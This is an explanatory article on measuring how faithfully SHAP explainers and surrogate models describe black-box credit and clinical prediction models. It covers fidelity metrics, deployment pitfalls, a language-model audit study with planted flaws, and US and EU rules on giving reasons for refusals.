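A mimic trained on real applicants is better suited to conditional SHAP, because its fidelity on real data limits the error. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) use a mimic to estimate the conditional payoffs in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*. They fit a shallow tree to the black box's predictions, with a sum of curves in each leaf instead of a single number. A coalition's payoff is the average of the leaves' predictions, weighted by the probability that an applicant with the known feature values reaches each leaf.

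Zhou and colleagues train a small random forest at each split to estimate the probability of each branch from the known features, whereas the path-dependent algorithm uses training counts. If the lender's tree tests for a missed payment and only high debt is known, the training counts give a probability of 0.5 for a missed payment. A well-trained forest would give 0.98, which leads to the correct conditional values, 0.26 and 0.24. To save time, the forests use only the few features most closely related to each split. With three such features, the method trains eight models per split.

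They tested it on simulated data whose true conditional values they could calculate. The table shows relative squared errors in global importance for a linear function of 13 features, some correlated in groups.

| Correlation | Surrogate tree | Marginal approximation | Average absolute TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| 0.4 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

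For a function with interactions, the surrogate's error at a correlation of 0.9 was 0.0025, compared with 0.26 and 0.18 for the other two methods. These comparisons favor the surrogate because it was the only one of the three meant to estimate the benchmark quantity. The marginal approximation estimates a different quantity, and averages of absolute SHAP values are not directly comparable with the benchmark, which divides the variance of the output.

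At a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate gave 5.5% and 3.9% of the importance to two features that the function didn't use. Both figures are close to the true conditional values.

### When one language model stands in for another

Researchers often can't inspect the internals of a commercial language model, so they study an open one and hope the explanation carries over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The surrogates were models that other companies had trained for general use, not mimics trained on another model's outputs, so the results don't show how well a mimic would do.

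The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, the researchers recorded the log-odds of the two answers, then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change, which is that sentence's attribution. This is the marginal contribution of the last feature to join, so it isn't a full Shapley value, but the residual identity applies to it in the same way. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated r², the squared correlation between the two models' numbers.

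The median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Over seven test settings, predictions agreed more closely than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. With single words removed instead of sentences, the median for attributions on BoolQ fell to 0.168, while the median for predictions stayed at 0.719.

Part of the gap reflects how easily the models agree on the answer. If both models give high log-odds to most questions whose answer is "yes" and low log-odds to the rest, the two clusters alone produce a high correlation. Removing a sentence compares a model with itself on the same question, so this difference between questions cancels out. Holding the correct answer fixed changes the result considerably:

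| BoolQ prompts | r² for predictions | r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows reverse the gap, but selecting cases that both models got right also restricts the range of predictions, which tends to lower their correlation. The middle rows are the fairer comparison, and they suggest that the models agree only moderately on attributions and about as much on finer differences in confidence. The paper's summary that models agreeing on an answer "often disagree on why" is still true, but the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates the contrast.

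Access to a model's internals didn't solve the problem. The open models had very similar attention patterns (median r² of 0.904), which record how strongly the network links different parts of the text. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (median r² of about 0.002).

A surrogate can still be useful for some prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time on the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. On the other prompts, Qwen identified the right sentence only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not predict when it would identify the right sentence.

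Chlenski and colleagues recommend directly measuring how well the surrogate's attributions agree with the target model's. This requires only probabilities, which some commercial services return. The Claude and GPT-5 models don't return them, so the researchers had to leave those models out. Even a high r² would not show that the attributions match in size, because correlation ignores scale. If a surrogate's attributions were all twice as large as the target model's, r² would still be 1.

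## How is the fidelity of an explanation measured?

"Fidelity" has three common meanings: how closely a mimic reproduces the black box's outputs, how close an estimate comes to the exact SHAP values, and how well the attributions predict the model's response when its inputs change. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, the mimic that used only debt matched 98% of the black box's decisions but identified the wrong feature.

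*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects. It sorted the proposals into 41 groups, 18 of which aim directly at fidelity. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score, and the review found no consensus on which to use. It didn't test the measures against each other.

### Matching the black box's outputs

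For yes-or-no decisions, the usual score is the agreement rate, or accuracy against the black box's labels. For numerical scores it is R²:

R² = 1 − E[ (f(x) − g(x))² ] / Var( f(x) )

Here f is the black box and g is the mimic. A perfect mimic has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the black box's average output has an R² of 0.

Accuracy is misleading when one decision is rare. Suppose the vendor approves 970 of 1,000 applicants. A mimic model that approves everyone agrees with the vendor 97% of the time. Its output never changes, so its SHAP values are all 0 and it can't explain any of the 30 refusals. Per-class fidelity, which is accuracy calculated separately for each decision, would be 100% for approvals and 0% for refusals.

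| Mimic | Accuracy | Fidelity on approvals | Fidelity on refusals | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 97% | 100% | 0% | −0.03 |
| Also catches 10 of the 30 refusals | 98% | 100% | 33% | 0.31 |

DFKI, the German research center that hosts the VXAI review online, notes that researchers have defined the classes by either the true outcomes or the black box's predictions. A lender that must explain every refusal needs to define them by the predictions, because some of the people refused would have repaid.

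Microsoft's MimicExplainer has a "replication measure", which returns accuracy for classification and R² for regression. It would give the approve-everyone mimic 0.97. In *Question. How good is my surrogate model?*, SamiurRahman1 (2022) asked the package's developers on GitHub for simple ways to judge a surrogate. A maintainer replied that the measure only shows how well the surrogate fits the teacher and "doesn't tell you how accurate the explanations themselves are". The maintainer also suggested running an error-analysis tool with the teacher's predictions as the true labels, to find where the surrogate differs from the teacher. The function's input is called "training_data", but a lender should pass it applications the mimic hasn't seen.

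A local mimic such as LIME's only has to match the black box near one case, so its fidelity score means little unless we know how wide an area counts as near. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the typical gap between the two models' probabilities on 50,000 artificial neighbors. For a naive Bayes classifier of wines, LIME's error was 0.009 with a neighborhood width of 0.1, 0.258 with a width of 1, and 0.848 with a width of 4. The error of their own method, which fits a bent line instead of a straight one, also rose, from 0.003 to 0.226. Small neighborhoods are easier to match partly because the black box's output hardly changes there, so even a constant would have a small error.

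### Accuracy about the world

A mimic can match a model's predictions closely and still predict the actual outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear mimic to its predictions and an ordinary linear model to the costs themselves.

| Model | R² against the network | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|---|
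| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on costs | Not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear mimic of the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The mimic had high fidelity but predicted costs worse than the ordinary linear model, probably in part because of this particular network. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the same large sample, the gap of 0.11 between them would equal the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network's total error was only 0.13, so most of it would be error of this kind, which a faithful mimic should copy.

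Eshbaugh's housing experiment shows that a mimic's fidelity to a model is different from its accuracy. He trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. A linear mimic had an R² of about 0.65 against the network's predictions, both in those districts and in the richest tenth. In the middle group, the network's typical error in predicting prices was 0.52 and the mimic's was 0.72. In the richest tenth, the network's error was 0.93 and the mimic's was 0.84, so the mimic predicted prices better there even though its fidelity was about the same.

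High fidelity supports the lender's claims about how the vendor's model scores people, but the lender can only learn from repayment records whether missed payments predict default. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing a surrogate with a readable model trained directly on the outcomes. If the readable model predicts about as well as the black box, the lender may not need the black box.

### Distance from the exact SHAP values

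Tests of estimators such as Kernel SHAP often use the relative squared error, which Musco and Witter chose because it is easy to interpret:

relative squared error = Σ (estimated φᵢ − φᵢ)² / Σ φᵢ²

For the one-neuron network, the exact values were 1.5 and 0.5, and the deep explainer gave 1.33 and 0.67. The relative squared error is 0.022. Its square root is 0.15, so the error is 15% of the attributions' overall size. The sum check doesn't detect this error because both pairs of values add up to 2.

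A loan officer may care more about the order of the reasons. Kendall's τ is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. *MCIR* (2026), which compares a full and a lightweight version of one explainer, converts τ to (1 − τ)/2, which equals the share of pairs in opposite orders when there are no ties.

An estimator can score very differently on measures of size and order. Suppose four features have exact values of 0.30, 0.29, 0.05 and 0.01, and an estimator swaps the first two values. The relative squared error is only 0.001, but the applicant receives a different main reason and τ falls to 0.67. An estimator that doubles every attribution has a relative squared error of 1 but a perfect τ.

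If a refusal letter lists only a few reasons, the overlap between the top features matters most. *MCIR* divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The benchmark in *shapiq* (2024) includes Precision@5, the share of an estimator's top five features that are also in the true top five. Two lists of four reasons with three in common score 0.6 by the first formula and 0.75 by the second, so the figures aren't interchangeable.

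All these measures need exact values as a reference. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists model types that have efficient exact algorithms, including tree ensembles, linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. A lender can also evaluate every coalition for a model with up to about 20 features, or use Verified SHAP on a small neural network. If the lender can only query a larger model, it could train a tree ensemble on the vendor's scores, compute that ensemble's exact values with the interventional algorithm, and test its kernel settings on the ensemble. The settings might still work less well on the vendor's model.

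A fair comparison also requires the methods to explain the same thing. In one benchmark, Mohammadi and colleagues made every method explain the same value function, fitted model and inputs. Where they had a reference, they reported the largest error in any single attribution. This is a better measure for explanations of individual refusals than the average error, which can hide one badly wrong reason.

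One run of an estimator may not show how much its answers vary, so Boetius and colleagues repeated Kernel SHAP 100 times with the largest feasible samples. The 100 runs took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, 123 on credit default and 351 on the auto data. Verified SHAP computed the exact values in less time on the mushroom and auto data, and took ten seconds longer on credit default. For small networks like these, measuring an estimator's spread can therefore take as long as computing the exact values.

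### Deletion and insertion tests

Exact SHAP values can still be a poor guide to how the model behaves. A deletion test masks one feature at a time, starting with the one the explainer ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. With a good ranking, the score falls quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature masked and restores them in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Each test reports the area under its curve:

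area = (1/n) Σ ½ [ f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

where the sum runs over the n steps and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after step k.

The vendor's score from the earlier example is AB + C, where A is a missed payment, B is high debt and C is a recent bankruptcy. The applicant has all three problems and scores 2. When masking sets a feature to 0, the exact SHAP values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, so a SHAP ranking puts C first.

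| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| A, C, B | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 |

The deletion test gives the same result for the SHAP ranking as for one that puts the missed payment first, because removing either problem lowers the score by 1. The insertion test separates the two rankings, because only the bankruptcy raises the score on its own. Random rankings average 0.78 on both tests, so a deletion area of 0.67 is only a little better than chance. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of image explanations, combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. This gives the three rankings 0.33, 0 and −0.33.

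Neither test depends on the sizes of the attributions, so values of 100 for C, 2 for A and 1 for B would score as well as the exact ones.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a quicker check, which measures the share of cases where changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. Exact SHAP values can fail this check. For example, the earlier model refuses anyone with either problem, so removing just one of an applicant's two problems does not change the prediction.

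### Infidelity

Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, does take the sizes into account:

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Here I is a random change to the input, and φ·I is the change in output that the attributions predict. For the applicant with three problems, I contains a 1 for each problem that the test removes. The table compares the exact SHAP values with attributions of 1 for each problem, the amount the score falls when any one problem is removed.

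| Attributions for A, B and C | Infidelity, one problem removed | Infidelity, two problems removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 (exact SHAP) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Which explanation scores better depends on how many features the test removes at once. Sarpong and Commey show that a weighted least-squares fit minimizes infidelity for any chosen distribution of changes. Kernel SHAP is also a weighted least-squares fit. If a tester removes features as often as Kernel SHAP's weights specify, no other attributions with the correct total can have lower infidelity than the exact SHAP values. SHAP may therefore score well mainly because the test removes features the way SHAP does.

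### Judging a short list of reasons

Two further tests apply to a selected set of features R instead of a full set of attributions:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

A good set of reasons has low sufficiency, because the reasons alone nearly reproduce the score, and high comprehensiveness, because the score falls without them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

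Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to anyone with a missed payment or a recent bankruptcy, and raises it to 1 if the person also has high debt. An applicant has all three problems, and the letter can state only one reason.

| Reason given | Score with only this problem | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High debt | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

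The missed payment wins on sufficiency and the debt wins on comprehensiveness. Exact SHAP values don't settle the matter, because each problem gets ⅓.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts aren't measurement errors. The demand for a faithful explanation leaves open which claim about the model to test, which comparisons test it, and how to combine the results. They think these choices should depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure, which ranks lists of a fixed length by average SHAP value, and find that this use justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unresolved. Choosing by use seems right to me for the letter above. An applicant who wants to know which single change would help needs to hear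 about the debt, since clearing the missed payment alone wouldn't help.

### Masking rules decide winners

All these tests need a rule for masking a feature, and the rule can determine which explainer scores best. Suppose a linear score adds 0.4 for each missed payment and 0.1 for each $10,000 of debt. For an applicant with one missed payment and $60,000 of debt, the missed payment adds 0.4 and the debt adds 0.6. If masking sets a feature to zero, removing the debt changes the score more, so an explainer that ranks features by contribution does best. If masking instead adds the same random number to either feature, with debt counted in units of $10,000, masking missed payments changes the score four times as much, so an explainer that ranks features by coefficient does best.

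In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models. When masked inputs are replaced with zeros, the best explainers include Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which masks one part of the input at a time, but with uniform noise the best are methods that use the model's slopes. The researchers also ran deletion tests on more than 15 explainers with an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed substantially with the masking rule.

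Insertion ranked explainers more consistently than deletion across 11 masking rules and 14,000 explanations. This consistency is worrying because it came from scoring images unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which contributed about 80% of the insertion score. Insertion starts from a completely masked image, so the explainer that makes the picture look normal soonest scores highest. For deletion, 80% of the score came from more familiar images. None of the existing masking rules that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the image familiar.

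Loan data have the same problem, because a deletion test that fills in masked features from background rows creates the same hybrid applicants as marginal SHAP. If the model's outputs for those hybrids are arbitrary, the test and the explainer share a flaw that the test won't reveal. Drawing the masked values from similar applicants avoids most hybrids, but then the test suits conditional SHAP. A tester can at least report results for both ways of filling in masked values.

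*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* directly optimizes the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a measure stops being an independent check once an explainer optimizes for it.

### Retraining and known answers

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues developed, avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the masked data. The tester masks the top k% of features according to the explainer, retrains, and compares the result with random masking:

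ROAR score = accuracy after random masking − accuracy after masking the top k%

A higher score suggests a better explainer, but the test measures a retrained model, not the one that made the decision. Suppose the outcome equals A, the missed-payment column, and the original model is f = A. If the tester removes A, the new model can use debt and keep 98% accuracy. Removing debt instead leaves accuracy at 100%, so masking one of the two columns at random gives an average of 99%. The correct explanation therefore scores only one percentage point, even though the original model depends entirely on A. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and a lender can't retrain a vendor's model.

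ROAD (Remove and Debias) doesn't require retraining the model. According to *Smaller is Better* (2025), which uses it to test explanations of vehicle AI systems, ROAD replaces the removed features with noisy linear estimates to keep the inputs realistic. Correlated features are a problem for this method too. If an applicant's missed payment were removed, an estimate based on their high debt would usually restore it, and the model's score would barely change.

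A test with a known answer avoids the choice of masking rule. If a tester knows which k features a model uses, the score can be the share of them in the explainer's top k. Tests with some form of known answer are the most popular approach in the VXAI review, used in 119 publications. But many of these publications treat people's opinions of what should matter as the truth. Their tests measure how plausible an explanation looks, so an accurate explanation of a badly trained model would fail.

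A safer test is to plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and then check whether the explainer finds it. Sarpong and Commey describe such a protocol for text, where the shortcuts are giveaway words, and auditors can plant a flaw in a loan model in the same way. The confirmation step matters because a model may ignore the shortcut, and a correct explainer should then ignore it too.

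A randomization check, which doesn't require knowing the correct attributions, replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and tests whether the attributions change. If they don't, they can't reflect what the model learned. A change is only weak evidence of fidelity, because inaccurate attributions can change too.

### When explainers and measures disagree

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several fidelity measures correlated only weakly with each other and that the best explainer by one measure was often the worst by another.

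A low correlation doesn't show that either explainer is wrong. Marginal and conditional SHAP gave our applicant different values, and both were exact. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that the explainers use the same output scale, features, value function and baseline, and measuring each one's estimation error against a longer run. Any disagreement that remains is worth investigating.

Their ten-item checklist asks researchers to publish the information that such a comparison needs. They illustrate it with a short report on a credit-risk model:

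| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| Features | 14 columns |
| Baseline | 1,000 rows of training data |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Coalition strategy | TreeSHAP's exact recursion |
| Mathematical properties | Attributions add up, plus the other Shapley axioms |
| Approximation | Exact, no sampling error |
| Randomization check | Cosine similarity below 0.1 after randomizing the model |
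| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 with small random noise |
| Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example is much more informative than a bare chart of SHAP values, but a lender would still have questions. "No sampling error" is true only for those 1,000 background rows. An infidelity of 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of 0.11, or 11 percentage points of default probability, and without a random baseline the reader can't tell whether that is good. The checklist also includes a measure of stability, which the example omits. The checklist covers local attributions and not global surrogates, so it has no item for a mimic's output fidelity.

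### What to report for each explainer

For any explainer, a careful report names the value function, background data and output scale. It gives at least one test of the model's behavior under two masking rules, next to the result for a random ranking. The other measurements depend on the explainer:

| Explainer | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Tree, interventional | Number of background rows, and how much the attributions change with a new sample of rows |
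| Tree, path-dependent | Difference from the interventional values for a sample of applicants |
| Deep | Sum check, plus relative squared error and top-reason agreement on cases with exact values |
| Kernel | Number of coalitions and background rows, standard errors, and how often repeated runs give the same top reasons |
| Mimic | Per-class fidelity or R² on unseen applications, R² on hybrids, attribution error against the black box's own SHAP values, and changes after retraining |

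A mimic's attribution error is the most expensive of these to measure when the black box belongs to a vendor, because the lender has to run the kernel explainer on the vendor's model. At the earlier figure of about $1,140 per case, checking 20 refusals would cost $22,800. Comparing each refusal with one randomly drawn background row instead of 50 would cut the total to about $460. The lender would have to compute the mimic's SHAP values against the same row, and would learn how well the two models' attributions agree for those pairs of applicants.

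## What can these explainers reveal about a model in use?

What the explainers can reveal depends on the user's access to the model. A lender that owns the model file can run any of them, an outside auditor can learn a lot by querying the model, and a refused applicant can run none of them. In all three cases, the trained model is only part of the system that makes the decision.

### Owner, auditor and applicant

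| Person | Access | Explainers | Possible conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Model file, training data, free queries | All that suit the model | What the stored model does with any input, with exact marginal SHAP values for trees, linear models and some small networks |
| Auditor | Queries, a sample of applications | Kernel and mimic | What the model does with inputs like the ones queried |
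| Applicant | One application, one decision, perhaps a letter | None | Whether the lender had the right facts |

The owner and the auditor can both change one input and query the model again to see how the score changes, which even exact SHAP values don't show. The auditor's queries may also go through the system that serves real applicants, whereas the owner may be explaining a model file that is no longer in use. An auditor with repayment records can check whether the scores predict default.

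A single refusal is consistent with many models. An applicant with a missed payment and high debt would get the same answer from a model that uses only payments, one that uses only debt, one that requires both problems for a refusal and one that requires either. If the letter blames a missed payment, the applicant can check whether they missed one, but not whether the model used it. An online calculator would help by letting the applicant enter the same details without the debt. If the result is still a refusal, this rules out the model that uses only debt and the one that requires both problems.

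An owner can also make a model's explanations misleading, so an auditor should check them independently.

### What changes in deployment

Before an application reaches the model, the lender's software may fill in missing values, rescale numbers and compute new columns. According to Microsoft, the Azure toolkit can trace attributions from these engineered columns back to the original ones only if the user supplies the transformation steps and each step works on a single original column. A debt-to-income ratio uses two original columns, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

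The lender can instead treat the preprocessing and the model as one black box and run the kernel explainer on the original columns. Suppose the score equals the ratio of debt to income. The applicant owes $30,000 on an income of $50,000 and scores 0.6, while a reference applicant owes $20,000 on $100,000 and scores 0.2. The Shapley values are 0.15 for debt and 0.25 for income. The main reason for the higher score is now low income, whereas in an explanation of the engineered column it would be the ratio, and both explanations are correct.

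Most explanations also cover only the score, although the applicant cares about the decision. Suppose a missed payment adds 0.4 to the score, and high debt and a recent bankruptcy add 0.3 each. The applicant has all three problems, and the reference applicant has none.

| Output explained | Missed payment | High debt | Recent bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Refusal at 0.65 or above | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
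| Refusal at 0.8 or above | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a cutoff of 0.65, the applicant must clear the missed payment or fix two problems to get the loan, while with a cutoff of 0.8, fixing any one problem is enough. The lender can move the cutoff without changing the model or the attributions for the score.

Updating the model causes a different problem when the explainer is a separate file. Microsoft's guide describes a lightweight "scoring explainer" that the lender saves and registers under its own name and version. For each application, the service gets the score from the model file and the attributions from the explainer file. If the lender retrains the model but doesn't update the explainer, it will send out decisions from the new model with reasons based on the old one.

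Checking that the attributions add up may not reveal that an explainer is out of date. Suppose the lender replaces f = A, which uses only missed payments, with g = B, which uses only debt. For an applicant with both problems, the old explainer still gives 0.5 to the missed payment, and the total is still correct. On the earlier figures, the total would be wrong only for the two in every 100 applicants who have just one of the problems. Recording the model's version with each explanation is more reliable. The same applies to a mimic, which is also a separate model that goes out of date when the original changes.

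Explanations can change without any change to the model. If the share of applicants with a missed payment falls from 50% to 20%, the marginal SHAP value of a missed payment for the model f = A rises from 0.5 to 0.8 once the lender updates its background data. Path-dependent tree SHAP values stay the same until the model is retrained, because they use counts from the training data.

Drift can also reveal a bad mimic. If 18 of every 100 new applicants have only high debt and two have only a missed payment, agreement between the model f = A and its mimic g = B drops from 98% to 80%.

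### An audit with planted flaws

In their November 2026 preprint, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang tested how much an auditor can learn from a model's predictions alone. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The models use 25 facts recorded when each patient entered the trial to predict either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months.

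For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a sum of curves for single features and some pairs), an ensemble of boosted trees and a neural network. The training data came from 11,749 earlier patients, and 7,686 later patients formed the test set. Liu and Yang kept these eight models clean and made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32. Each flaw adds an error δ to the model's log-odds:

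f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

- **Underestimated subgroup:** δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women with a loss of half the visual field. This turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- **Reversed risk factor:** δ is −2[f(x) − f(x_ref)], where x_ref is the same patient with one factor set to a reference value, such as "absent". The factor's effect keeps its size but changes sign.
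- **Implausible step:** δ is +1 or −1 above an arbitrary cutoff, such as an age of 69.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. Its only tool ran code that could send made-up patients to the audited model and get back log-odds. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. Astra audited each model three times, with a median of 12 tool calls per run. One call could score many patients, so this approach would cost more with a vendor that charges per score.

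Astra had to write a surrogate for each model, using linear terms, bends at chosen cutoffs and products of two features. Liu and Yang compared Astra's surrogates with an analyst's, which they fitted by least squares in a fixed form.

| Model audited | Astra's surrogate, mean R² | Analyst's surrogate, mean R² |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
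| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, which probably explains some of the difference. A clinician couldn't take in 128 terms at a glance. Access to the weights raised the mean R² for the two clean neural networks only from 0.947 to 0.951.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. Astra missed only the smallest of the reversals. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew which kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra also knew the three kinds of flaw, from its prompt, but had no such list.

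A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a flaw in the model. For example, an error of −1 in the log-odds for 6% of patients has a variance of only 0.056. If the model's log-odds had a variance of 2, a surrogate that missed this error completely would lose only about 0.03 in R².

### Too many reported problems

Astra reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the check Liu and Yang had specified in advance. They had expected no more than 10% to fail.

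Their explanation, which they worked out after seeing the results, is that the check measured the model's average behavior and required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of Astra's reports described what happened at one cutoff or for one type of patient. They sorted the failures as follows:

| Reports that failed the check | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real on average, at least half the reported size, but below 0.25 | 412 | 63% |
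| True for at least 5% of training patients | 79 | 12% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 25% |

On this account, Astra invented or overgeneralized at most 15% of its checkable reports. The explanation is plausible, because boosted trees and explainable boosting machines have many small steps, and by far the most reports were about those models. But Liu and Yang chose the thresholds for these categories after the fact, so these figures are less reliable than the 60%.

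The order of the list in such an audit is only a limited guide to which problems are real. When Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs. But it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those the first problem listed wasn't in the model. An auditor who doesn't know whether a flaw exists therefore needs to check each report with more queries, which a program can do without outcome data.

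A faithful description of the model was also a poor source of medical discoveries. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs. Of the relationships that passed a check on the training data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% found with an ordinary regression scan.

The study shows that a surrogate built from queries can closely reproduce models like these, and that queries can expose large flaws of kinds the auditor is looking for. It covers one language model and one dataset, with artificial flaws. It didn't test SHAP, so it doesn't show whether the kernel explainer would have done better.

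The residual identity, SHAP(f′) = SHAP(f) + SHAP(δ), gives some idea of what SHAP would show. One planted flaw lowers the log-odds by 1 for women with a severe stroke syndrome. Suppose half the patients are women, a quarter have the syndrome, and the two are independent. For a woman with the syndrome, the flaw then lowers the marginal SHAP value for sex by 0.31 and the value for the syndrome by 0.56. Her chart would make the syndrome look less dangerous than it is, but wouldn't show that the error affects only women. To see that, an auditor would have to compare the syndrome's SHAP values for women and men.

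### What American lenders must tell applicants

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell refused applicants the main factors behind the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the act, in a rule titled *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective July 21, 2026. The changes concern disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs, so they appear not to affect the duty to give reasons.

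According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule effectively ends liability under the act for disparate impact, where a neutral policy has unequal effects on different groups. An auditor can still use queries to show that a model refuses one group more often, but that finding alone now carries much less legal weight under the act.

Regulation B's official commentary has long required the stated reasons to be factors that the system actually scored. This favors marginal SHAP over conditional SHAP, because conditional SHAP can assign importance to a debt column that the model never uses. The commentary also lets lenders choose the reasons in more than one way, such as by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored just high enough to pass.

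That choice can change the letter. In the earlier score, a missed payment adds 0.4 and high debt adds 0.3. Suppose the two comparison groups look like this:

| Comparison group | Share with a missed payment | Share with high debt | SHAP, missed payment | SHAP, high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Barely approved | 10% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Debt ranks above the missed payment in the first comparison and below it in the second. Neither ranking is an estimation error, so a lender should choose the comparison group in advance and use it consistently.

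### The European right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the act. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, says systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

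The duty falls on the lender, as the deployer, even if a vendor built the model. A lender with only query access could therefore have to explain scores without being able to inspect the model's internals. SHAP values would provide only part of the explanation, because they don't show the cutoff or how the loan officer used the score.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes precedence. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means, so Article 86 may matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, describes draft EU guidelines under which a system can still be high-risk when a person is involved.

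It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right in Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but a recent amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86 itself, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were postponed.

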